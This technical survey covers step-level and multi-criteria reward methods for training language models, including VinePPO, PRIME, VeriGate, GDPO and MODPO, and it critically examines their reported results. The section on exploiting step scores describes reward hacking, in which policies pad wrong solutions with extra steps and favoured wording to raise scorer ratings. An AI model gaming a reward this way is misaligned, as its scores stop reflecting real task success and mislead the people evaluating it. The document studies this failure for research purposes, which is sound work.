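VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) needs no step scorer. In the paper's experiments, PPO's value model barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. VinePPO replaces it with sampled continuations, normally nine from each step, and uses the change in success rate as the step's advantage. In the worked case above, every token in step 3 would have an advantage of −0.625, and the tokens in steps 1 and 2 would have zero. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and up to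 three times less running time, including sampling time. Its only reward is still a check of the final answer, so the gain comes from better credit assignment and not from any new information about the steps.

Process advantage verifiers learn to predict such changes, so that training doesn't have to sample continuations from every new step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, add that a different model, called the prover, should write the continuations. A very strong prover would reach the right answer every time, even after a poor step, and a very weak one would always fail, so neither model's results would separate good steps from bad ones. A suitable prover may be weaker than the policy in training. In experiments with Gemma models, they report that using these scores alongside the final-answer reward gave more than 6% higher accuracy than the final-answer reward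 alone, and required five to six times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) learns to score every token from final-answer labels alone. It trains a second language model so that the log-ratio of its probabilities to a reference model's, summed over a solution's tokens, predicts whether the solution is right. Each token's log-ratio serves as its reward, as in DPO. PRIME keeps updating this second model on the policy's latest solutions, which makes the model's errors harder to exploit, and combines the token rewards with the final-answer reward. Compared with training on final answers alone, PRIME reached the same training reward 2.5 times as fast, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. But, as with DPO, the labels don't determine how the score should be divided among the tokens.

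Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) applies step labels to preference pairs. It finds the first wrong step in a solution, samples a correct replacement from the same point, and trains the model to prefer the replacement. Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three points for models with over 70 billion parameters, and Step-DPO beat ordinary DPO in the same paper. This is the strongest case for explicit step labels in training, although the method depends on finding the first error reliably.

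DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and abandoned them, for these reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
- A policy will eventually exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process.

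DeepSeek accepted that process reward models, which score each reasoning step, can rank finished answers and guide a search, but considered their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. Its R1-Zero model, trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, went from 15.6% to over 70% on AIME 2024. Final-answer rewards can therefore be enough for large gains, but it is unclear whether step credit would have added to them, because DeepSeek published no controlled comparison with a method such as VinePPO.

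### Is feedback on the final answer statistically harder to learn from?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from final-answer rewards does not require vastly more data than learning from step rewards, even though a final-answer reward gives only one number for a long chain of decisions. In the paper's setting, a solution has $H$ steps, each step has a true reward, and the rewards add up to a total between 0 and 1. Process supervision reveals every step's reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

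Their method looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average total for a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the policy that collected the data to reach a given state and take a given action there. In the worst case, learning from step rewards also requires data in proportion to $C$, so having only the totals makes the problem harder by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

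The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards might cancel out. A reward function could be 0.3 too high on step 1 and 0.3 too low on step 2 and still match every total. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same state. If the errors before that state differed between solutions, no single set of errors after it could cancel them all, so some totals would be wrong.

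The theorem assumes that:

- a fixed policy collected all the data before learning began;
- the true step-reward function is among the candidates;
- $C$ is not too large, so the data cover the situations that good policies reach;
- the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next.

The coverage condition is hard to satisfy for language models because $C$ can be very large. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. Any complete path has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but any single choice has a probability of 1 in 2. If the state records only the number of steps taken, $C$ is therefore 2 for a policy that always takes the same path. If the state is the whole text so far, as it is for a language model, the last choice together with its history has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and $C$ becomes 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge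 this in their analysis of DPO. The two kinds of supervision remain equivalent in theory, but the data needed for either guarantee can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

In the theorem, "process supervision" also has a narrower meaning than most developers give it: revealing the true reward for each step. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the true reward for every earlier step is zero, and revealing those zeros adds no information. A person's judgement that step 3 is invalid does add information, but the theorem doesn't cover how much that helps.

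Step rewards can matter more when the learner has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from total rewards in a number of attempts polynomial in $H$, as long as one fixed data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But it also constructs a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function if the learner receives only total rewards, and roughly quadratically if it receives step rewards. Final-answer rewards can therefore make exploration much harder, even when they are adequate for learning from data that already contain good solutions.

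Jia and colleagues also show that the exact advantages of any fixed policy are safe to use as step rewards, because they leave the best policy unchanged. In the worked case, if step 4 gives the wrong answer, its value is zero, and the changes in value over the four steps are 0, 0, −0.625 and −0.125, which add up to −0.75. A solution that goes straight to the right answer has one change of +0.25. The two totals differ by exactly 1, as do the final rewards, because the intermediate values cancel.

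Methods that use the values themselves as rewards lack this property. The wrong solution would receive 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.125 + 0 = 1.625, while the direct solution would receive 1. Jia and colleagues prove with a different example that a policy trained on such values can fall short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

### Two tests from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Everything else stayed the same:

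| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The ten-point gap between the process and outcome rewards is far larger than the sampling error of about 1.4 points per score, but each result comes from a single training run. The mixture with 10% process reward scored 4.5 points below pure outcome reward. Palandye and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two signals, though it could also mean that results vary by several points from run to run.

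The process reward was averaged over the steps of a solution, and GRPO gave every token in that solution the same advantage, so individual steps did not receive their own credit. The experiment therefore compares two rewards for a complete response, one of which gives partial marks. The process reward also used the intermediate numbers from the reference solutions, which the outcome reward did not. Partial marks may help a small model that rarely gets everything right, but the experiment is not evidence for step-level credit assignment.

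The reasoning did not improve along with the accuracy. On 45 problems, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions after process-only training and in 40% after outcome-only training, and the number of steps differed from the reference by 6.5 and 3.6 respectively. These results contradict the abstract's claim that process rewards led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest validity, at 60%.

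*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when final answers provide no guidance. This addresses a weakness of GRPO: a model trained with it learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight solutions, all eight fail 66% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 46% of the problems in MATH produced such groups before training and 40% after one pass through the data.

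VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all of them are wrong, it scores the steps with a process reward model, gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, and compares these sums across the group. The average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, were:

| Training | Average accuracy |
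|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the reward, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The restriction matters more than the step-level credit. Adding it raised the average by 16.7 points when the step scores were combined into one reward for the whole response. With the restriction in place, giving each step its own credit added only 1.1 points.

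Agrawal and colleagues claim average gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures are averages of relative gains; average accuracy rose by only 3.0 and 1.6 points. For the larger model, more than two thirds of the claimed 12% comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, or one extra problem out of 30. For the smaller model, 2.1 of the 3.0 points came from AMC, a test of 83 problems, and without it Dr. GRPO would be ahead of VeriGate. The scorer also had 7 billion parameters, so the smaller model was learning from a larger one.

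### How a policy can exploit step scores

Agrawal and colleagues report a clear case of reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. They used the product of the step scores as the reward on problems that the model had failed in earlier training. The score climbed quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The wrong solutions with high scores were longer than other wrong solutions, had more steps and repeated certain stylistic words. Extra steps can't increase a product of numbers below 1, so the scorer must have been rating that style of writing too highly.

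One of these solutions is for a problem about a circle inside a square inside a circle inside a larger square. The task is to find the ratio of the smallest circle's area to the largest square's, which is π/8. The solution has neat numbered steps and correctly finds the radius of the smallest circle, but its final answer is wrong. The process reward model rated it highly.

Math-Shepherd's scorer, used as a second check, revealed the problem. The policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the training scorer but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriGate improved the reasoning. But both policies got only about 1.6% of the answers right in this comparison, so the claim depends on Math-Shepherd's scorer, which is also imperfect.

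Even accurate step scores can reward the wrong solution, depending on how they are combined. Imagine a sound argument of five steps, each with a score of 0.9, and a failing one of ten steps, where nine have a score of 1.0 and the fatal one has 0.1:

| Rule | Sound argument | Failing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 |

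If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can raise it by adding correct but unnecessary steps. Multiplying the scores instead favours short solutions, since ten steps scored at 0.95 give 0.60 and three give 0.86. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to pad their solutions, and others in which they learned to write hardly any steps. One remedy in their survey rewards the change in score from one step to the next, which stops a model from collecting the same credit repeatedly. Another, called PURE, concentrates on the worst step.

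VeriGate sums step scores, so it can still favor longer solutions over better ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount leaves the training signal unchanged. However, raising every step's score by the same amount increases the sums more for longer solutions. For example, the first step gets a credit of 6 in a solution with ten mediocre steps scored 0.6 each, but only 5 in a solution with five perfect steps scored 1 each.

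No rule for combining step scores helps if the scorer misses the error. In the railway answer from the first section, the last line follows from the three before it and contradicts only the first line of the answer. A scorer that checks each line against the lines just before it would rate the whole answer highly, even if the answer's score were that of its lowest-scoring step. To catch the error, the scorer has to compare the conclusion with the opening premise. Scoring steps therefore makes credit more precise but doesn't remove the need to judge the whole response.

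Several recent methods therefore use step scores only when the final answer is correct. On programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO adds a process reward only when the code passes its tests, and PAPO uses step scores only to rank correct solutions against each other. Liu and colleagues report that in PAPO's experiments, training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. These methods require a reliable check of the final answer, which is missing for tasks like writing a persuasive essay or weighing one value against another.

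### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation provides even denser feedback. A smaller student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, so the student doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes.

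If $\pi_T$ is the teacher, the score for a token is

$$\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student starts 80% of its railway answers with "Every" and the teacher only 20%, "Every" scores log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, before any contradiction appears. Adding up these scores over each response and averaging over the student's responses gives the negative of the student's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher, so training pushes the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete responses.

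A teacher model's token scores can teach a student how distant parts of a solution depend on each other, if the teacher has learned this itself. A teacher trained on final-answer rewards may have some of the foresight this requires. But the scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. Once the student has written a false premise, the teacher may give high probability to lines that follow from it.

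The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both runs began with the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from text written by larger Qwen3 models:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
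| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on all three tests, two in competition mathematics (AIME) and one in graduate-level science, with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Its lead on each AIME test is equivalent to two or three problems out of 30. The GPU-hours exclude training the larger teacher model, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that distillation can pass on a larger model's reasoning with relatively little computation, but not that token scores could replace final-answer rewards in training the strongest model, which has no better teacher to learn from.

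## What happens when a response must meet several criteria at once?

A check of the final answer measures one criterion, but people also want responses to be helpful, honest, complete, safe and reasonably short, and these aims can conflict. Most training methods combine the scores for each criterion into one number, usually a weighted sum, which is called scalarisation. In one experiment, a model trained on such a sum became more helpful but less truthful. The sum alone doesn't explain the drop in truthfulness, because other methods raised every score and reached a higher total. Most of the evidence comes from automatic judges, whose scores for different values overlap heavily.

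### Sentences, omissions and balance

A reader who knows the facts can mark a sentence as false without reading the rest of the response. Completeness depends on the question and the whole response, since an omission has no position in the text. Balance also depends on the whole response, since a paragraph of arguments for a policy isn't a fault if the next paragraph gives the arguments against it.

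Wu, Hu and colleagues built their training around this difference in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). For long answers to questions, they trained three reward models on human feedback:

- one scores irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in parts of sentences;
- one scores factual errors in each sentence;
- one scores completeness once, at the end of the response.

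PPO then receives each score, multiplied by the weight for its criterion, as a reward at the end of the text it rates. Suppose an answer has three sentences with factual scores of +1, −1 and +1, a completeness score of 0.5 for the whole answer, and weights of 1. The rewards are +1 after the first sentence, −1 after the second and +1.5 after the third. The rewards therefore show which sentence was false, but the weights still determine how much a false sentence matters compared with an omission. The relevance score favoured short answers and the completeness score favoured long ones, so a higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter.

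*2D-DPO* (2024) applies a similar idea to preference pairs. It divides each response into segments, scores every segment on several aspects, such as correctness and safety, and combines the aspect scores into one number per segment. Training then gives some segments more weight than others. This can single out a false sentence, but an omission isn't in any segment, so the method can address omissions only by rewarding segments that seem to make an answer more complete.

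### What a weighted sum hides

With a weight $w_k$ for each criterion, scalarisation replaces the separate rewards with

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k R_k(x,y).$$

Suppose a user asks about a disputed policy, and a judge scores how well each of three answers presents the two sides:

| Answer | Case for | Case against | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Argues only against | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
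| Presents both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No pair of weights that sum to 1 makes the third answer the best, because at least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the one-sided answers always scores at least 0.5. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) cites this as a general limit of fixed weights, which can miss balanced solutions even when no other solution is better on every criterion.

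Reporting the criteria separately doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that writes each one-sided answer half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria, so it looks balanced and better than a model that always presents both sides, even though none of its answers is balanced. Using each response's lower score as its reward would favour the answer that presents both sides. This is still a single reward for the whole response, so the problem comes from adding the scores.

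### Normalising each criterion first

GRPO can lose further information when it turns a summed reward into an advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two responses and two criteria, each scored 0 or 1. Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each criterion within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

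It then rescales the results across the batch, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger. Before that last step, the advantages with equal weights are:

| Scores of the two responses | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

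GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so a response that meets both criteria gets the same advantage as one that meets only the first. GDPO gives the response that meets both twice as much advantage as the other.

GDPO normalises each criterion's scores separately but still combines the results in a weighted sum. In the last row, one response meets the first criterion and the other meets the second, so each response's two advantages cancel. With equal weights, they also cancel in a group of three where the first criterion's scores are 1, 1, 0 and the second's are 0, 0, 1, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO preserves such differences in this group. Each score in the second set is 1 minus the corresponding score in the first, so the normalised values are exactly opposite and sum to zero for all three responses.

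Dividing each criterion's score by its standard deviation across a group of responses changes how much that criterion counts. Suppose 15 of 16 responses meet a length limit and eight are correct. If each criterion is scored 0 or 1, the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.50, so meeting the limit counts about twice as much as being correct, even though the designer gave both the same weight.

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool use, where a model must call the right program in the right format. They trained each model five times. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter version, GDPO led by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. On the smaller model, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does,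 gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

Some of GDPO's lead may come from putting the rewards on a common scale. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1, so correctness could dominate the sum. Rescaling the two rewards before giving their sum to GRPO would test this.

In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO". The programming experiments added a third reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO reduced errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points on four benchmarks, and its pass rates stayed within a point of GRPO's.

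Other researchers soon adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generation. None of these tasks tests a conflict between human values.

### When one criterion is much easier than another

A model can usually learn to write shorter answers sooner than to solve harder problems. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Slightly lowering the weight on length may not correct this imbalance. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong responses, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

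A different rule worked better: the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The rule added 3.1 points to GRPO's accuracy and 4.6 to GDPO's, about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO. The test has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one or two problems. The rule's effect on length is much clearer. The model could also no longer earn the length reward with short wrong answers, so changing the weight on that reward had a steadier effect.

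### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of requirements, often written for a particular prompt. For the railway question, the requirements might be that the answer names the 9:15, cites the timetable correctly and doesn't contradict itself. A judge marks each requirement, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the response meets. A requirement can cover a single span or the whole response, so a rubric doesn't in itself make training local or global.

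In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a checklist from each instruction and scored responses against it with an automatic judge and small checking programs. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results improved its scores on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, which is close to what the checklists reward.

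A checklist can still give a high score to an answer with a serious failure. If nine of ten items concern style and one concerns a dangerous dose of medicine, an answer that fails only the last item scores 0.9. Counting the other items only when the essential one passes would prevent this, much as in the mathematics experiment. *APE* instead uses GDPO when a vision-language model scores an image on several test points. This preserves more detail but doesn't make any one test point essential.

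### Several criteria in preference training

Preference pairs can also carry separate labels, since one response may be more helpful and the other more honest. MODPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), merges the criteria through DPO's implicit reward. It starts from the optimal policy for the weighted sum, solves for one criterion's reward, and fits the result to that criterion's pairs. For criterion $k$, the loss is

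$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\Delta\hat r-\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\,\Delta R_j\Big]\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Separate reward models supply the $R_j$.

For a pair labelled for helpfulness, with weights of 0.5 each for helpfulness and honesty, $\Delta\hat r$ is zero at the start of training. If the more helpful response is two points less honest, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 2, and the factor that scales the update is 0.12. If it is two points more honest, the factor is 0.88. MODPO therefore makes much larger updates towards responses that are better on both criteria than towards those that trade one for the other. The weights are fixed during training, so a different balance requires another run.

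Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, keep the criteria apart in the last layer of the network. In their multi-action-head DPO, all criteria share the main network, but each has its own output layer, or head, which turns the internal state into scores for the next token. A pair labelled for honesty trains the honesty head and the shared network. When generating text, the user can select one head or combine their scores with chosen weights:

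$$\sum_k w_k\,(W_k^\top h)=\Big(\sum_k w_k W_k\Big)^{\!\top}h$$

Here $h$ is the internal state and $W_k$ is the matrix of head $k$. The right-hand side shows that a weighted combination of heads is the same as a standard model with a single, averaged head, so the architecture can't represent any balance that a standard model couldn't. Any advantage must come from how it learns or from being able to change the combination weights afterwards.

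The heads also specialise less than their names suggest. On a truthfulness test, the truthfulness head scored 0.229 and the honesty head 0.230. In mathematics, the head trained only on pairs labelled for accuracy produced engaging explanations 86.7% of the time, up from 50.1% before training. Most of what the model learned must be in the shared network, where the updates for all criteria add up.

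Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead adjust the weights at every training step. They compute a DPO loss and its gradient for each criterion, then look for a combination of the gradients that doesn't worsen one criterion to improve the others. They start from the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small enough step using this gradient improves every criterion, unless no such step exists.

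Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The update moves against the combined gradient, and multiplying that gradient by each original one shows how fast each loss falls:

| Rule | Weights | Improvement in helpfulness | Improvement in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
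| MGDA-Decoupled, losses of 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.16, 0.84 | −1.08 | 1.20 |

MGDA-Decoupled, their new method, divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, so that criteria further from their goal get more weight. It then applies the weights to the original gradients. As the last row shows, this can make one criterion worse, so the method doesn't guarantee the shared improvement that Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe. The guarantee holds when the losses are equal. All DPO losses start at 0.69, so early in training the method behaves like MGDA.

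### Did merging the scores make the model less truthful?

Shen and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback prompts and reward models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. One run used PPO on the sum of the three rewards, normalised and given equal weight. The last column adds up the reported scores:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Total |
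|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| DPO on all pairs together | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 1.11 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| Multi-action-head DPO, equal weights | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO raised helpfulness the most but lowered the other two scores. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that keeping preference information separate helps balance the criteria better than summing them into one reward. But MODPO also merges the criteria, and it raised all three scores.

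The totals are further evidence that summing the rewards does not fully explain why PPO's model is less balanced. PPO was meant to raise a sum of rewards, yet the model trained with multi-action-head DPO has a higher total. PPO used normalised rewards, so it may have weighted the criteria differently from the last column, but helpfulness would have to count nearly five times as much as each of the other criteria for PPO's model to have the higher total. With weights closer to equal, the more balanced model would have scored higher on the sum PPO was meant to raise, and PPO's training failed to find such a model.

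The evidence that the unit of training is the cause is no stronger. PPO assigns credit by token and DPO by response, but PPO also trains on new responses and can exploit the reward models' errors, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. PPO is also sensitive to its settings, and the comparison included only one PPO baseline. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare PPO with RLOO, which gives all tokens in a response the same advantage. They could use the same reward models and prompts for both methods, and run each with summed rewards and with separately normalised rewards.

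Vári-Kakas and colleagues provide a cleaner test of merging, because two of their baselines both use DPO on complete responses. The first, CDPO, adds four ratings for each response and builds preference pairs from the totals. The second builds separate pairs for each criterion and gives the four losses equal weight. GPT-4o compared the outputs of the trained Gemma-2-2b-it with the highest-rated response in the data set. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points:

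| Training | Following instructions | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| CDPO, ratings added first | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Separate losses, equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Adding the ratings first lowered the helpfulness score by 2.2 points and the other scores by at most 1.2, except for honesty, which rose slightly. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the two baselines differed by at most 1.4 points. None of these differences resembles the fall in truthfulness under PPO.

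MGDA-Decoupled scored higher than the baseline of equally weighted losses on every criterion with both models, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. With 15,000 test prompts, the sampling error of each score is about 0.6 to 0.8 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested whether each method beat the untrained model, but not whether it beat the baseline. For Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled produced a statistically significant gain in overall quality, of 2.3 points.

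These small differences don't show that merging is harmless when values conflict, because UltraFeedback's ratings tend to agree. In Shen and colleagues' test set, helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.715, although they disagreed on 24.2% of samples. The researchers therefore also trained on 7,500 pairs in which one response was more helpful and the other more honest. Ordinary DPO on all of these pairs reduced helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. MODPO reached 0.613 for helpfulness and 0.339 for honesty, and multi-action-head DPO reached 0.612 and 0.353.

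Pooling contradictory labels can therefore do great damage, and using the weighted scores, as MODPO does, can avoid it. Contradictory signals in a shared output layer, which Shen and colleagues blame for the damage, can't be the whole explanation. When the same pair of responses has two opposite labels, DPO's loss is lowest if the model keeps its original preference between the responses, so fitting the labels doesn't require worse responses. Likelihood displacement, in which both responses lose probability to text outside the comparison data, could account for the rest, but the researchers didn't report the log-probabilities that would show whether it occurred.

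### Steering a trained model while it writes

Weights can also enter after training. *MAVIS* (2025) trains a small value model for each criterion, which estimates from an unfinished response how well it will turn out. At each token, the method combines these estimates with weights that the user chooses:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k w_k V_k(x,y_{\le t})\Big)$$

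A user can then ask for more honesty without retraining the language model. If the estimates are good, this guidance can account for text the model hasn't written yet, for the same reason the soft value function can.

Adding separate values can go wrong when two good outcomes exclude each other. Suppose that after token A, half the continuations score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty, and the other half score the reverse. After token B, every continuation scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, every response has a weighted total of 0.5, so the two tokens should be equally likely if the reference model gives them equal probability. But with $\beta=0.1$, the soft value of A is 0.93 for each criterion, because each value is computed as if the model could steer towards the half that scores well on that criterion. The weighted sum is then 0.93 for A and 0.5 for B, which makes A 74 times as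 likely. If the value models predict plain averages under one shared policy, the weighted sum is correct, but those averages don't account for better choices the model could make later.

Shen and colleagues tested a coarser kind of guidance. Their model proposed five continuations at a time, roughly a sentence or a paragraph long, and a reward model picked the best:

| Reward model used to choose | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
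|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

All three scores improved whichever reward model was used to select the text. Selecting for honesty improved truthfulness slightly more than selecting for truthfulness did. This could mean that the values support each other, or that the reward models respond to many of the same features. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because trained reward models for these criteria both selected the text and supplied the final scores.

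The criteria conflicted more clearly in tutoring conversations about programming, where guidance towards accuracy raised the accuracy score from 0.640 to 0.713 but lowered the engagement score from 0.338 to 0.266.

### What automatic judges can establish about values

A score labelled "honesty" is a prediction of how some person or model would rate a response's honesty. In Shen and colleagues' value tests, a language model supplied the preference labels used to train the reward models, so the scores show how far training moved responses towards that language model's ratings. PLOT's gain in helpfulness was also measured partly with a reward model.

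The researchers did compare an automatic judge with people for one criterion, how engaging a mathematical explanation is. Three people rated solutions to 100 problems, written before and after multi-action-head training:

| Judge | Engaging before | Engaging after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, the original judge | 46% | 85% |
| Person 1 | 39% | 68% |
| Person 2 | 62% | 91% |
| Person 3 | 80% | 94% |
| Majority of the three people | 64% | 87% |

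All four judges saw an improvement, so its direction is well supported, but its size is uncertain because their estimates ranged from 14 to 39 points. The automatic judge gave the largest figure. The Qwen judge agreed with the human majority on 77% of solutions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4o also rated the trained model higher, judging 96.8% of its solutions engaging, compared with 84.2% before training. The original judge's figure rose about three times as much in the main experiment, from 50.1% to 87.3%, although Shen and colleagues say the two judges' results closely match in both direction and scale.

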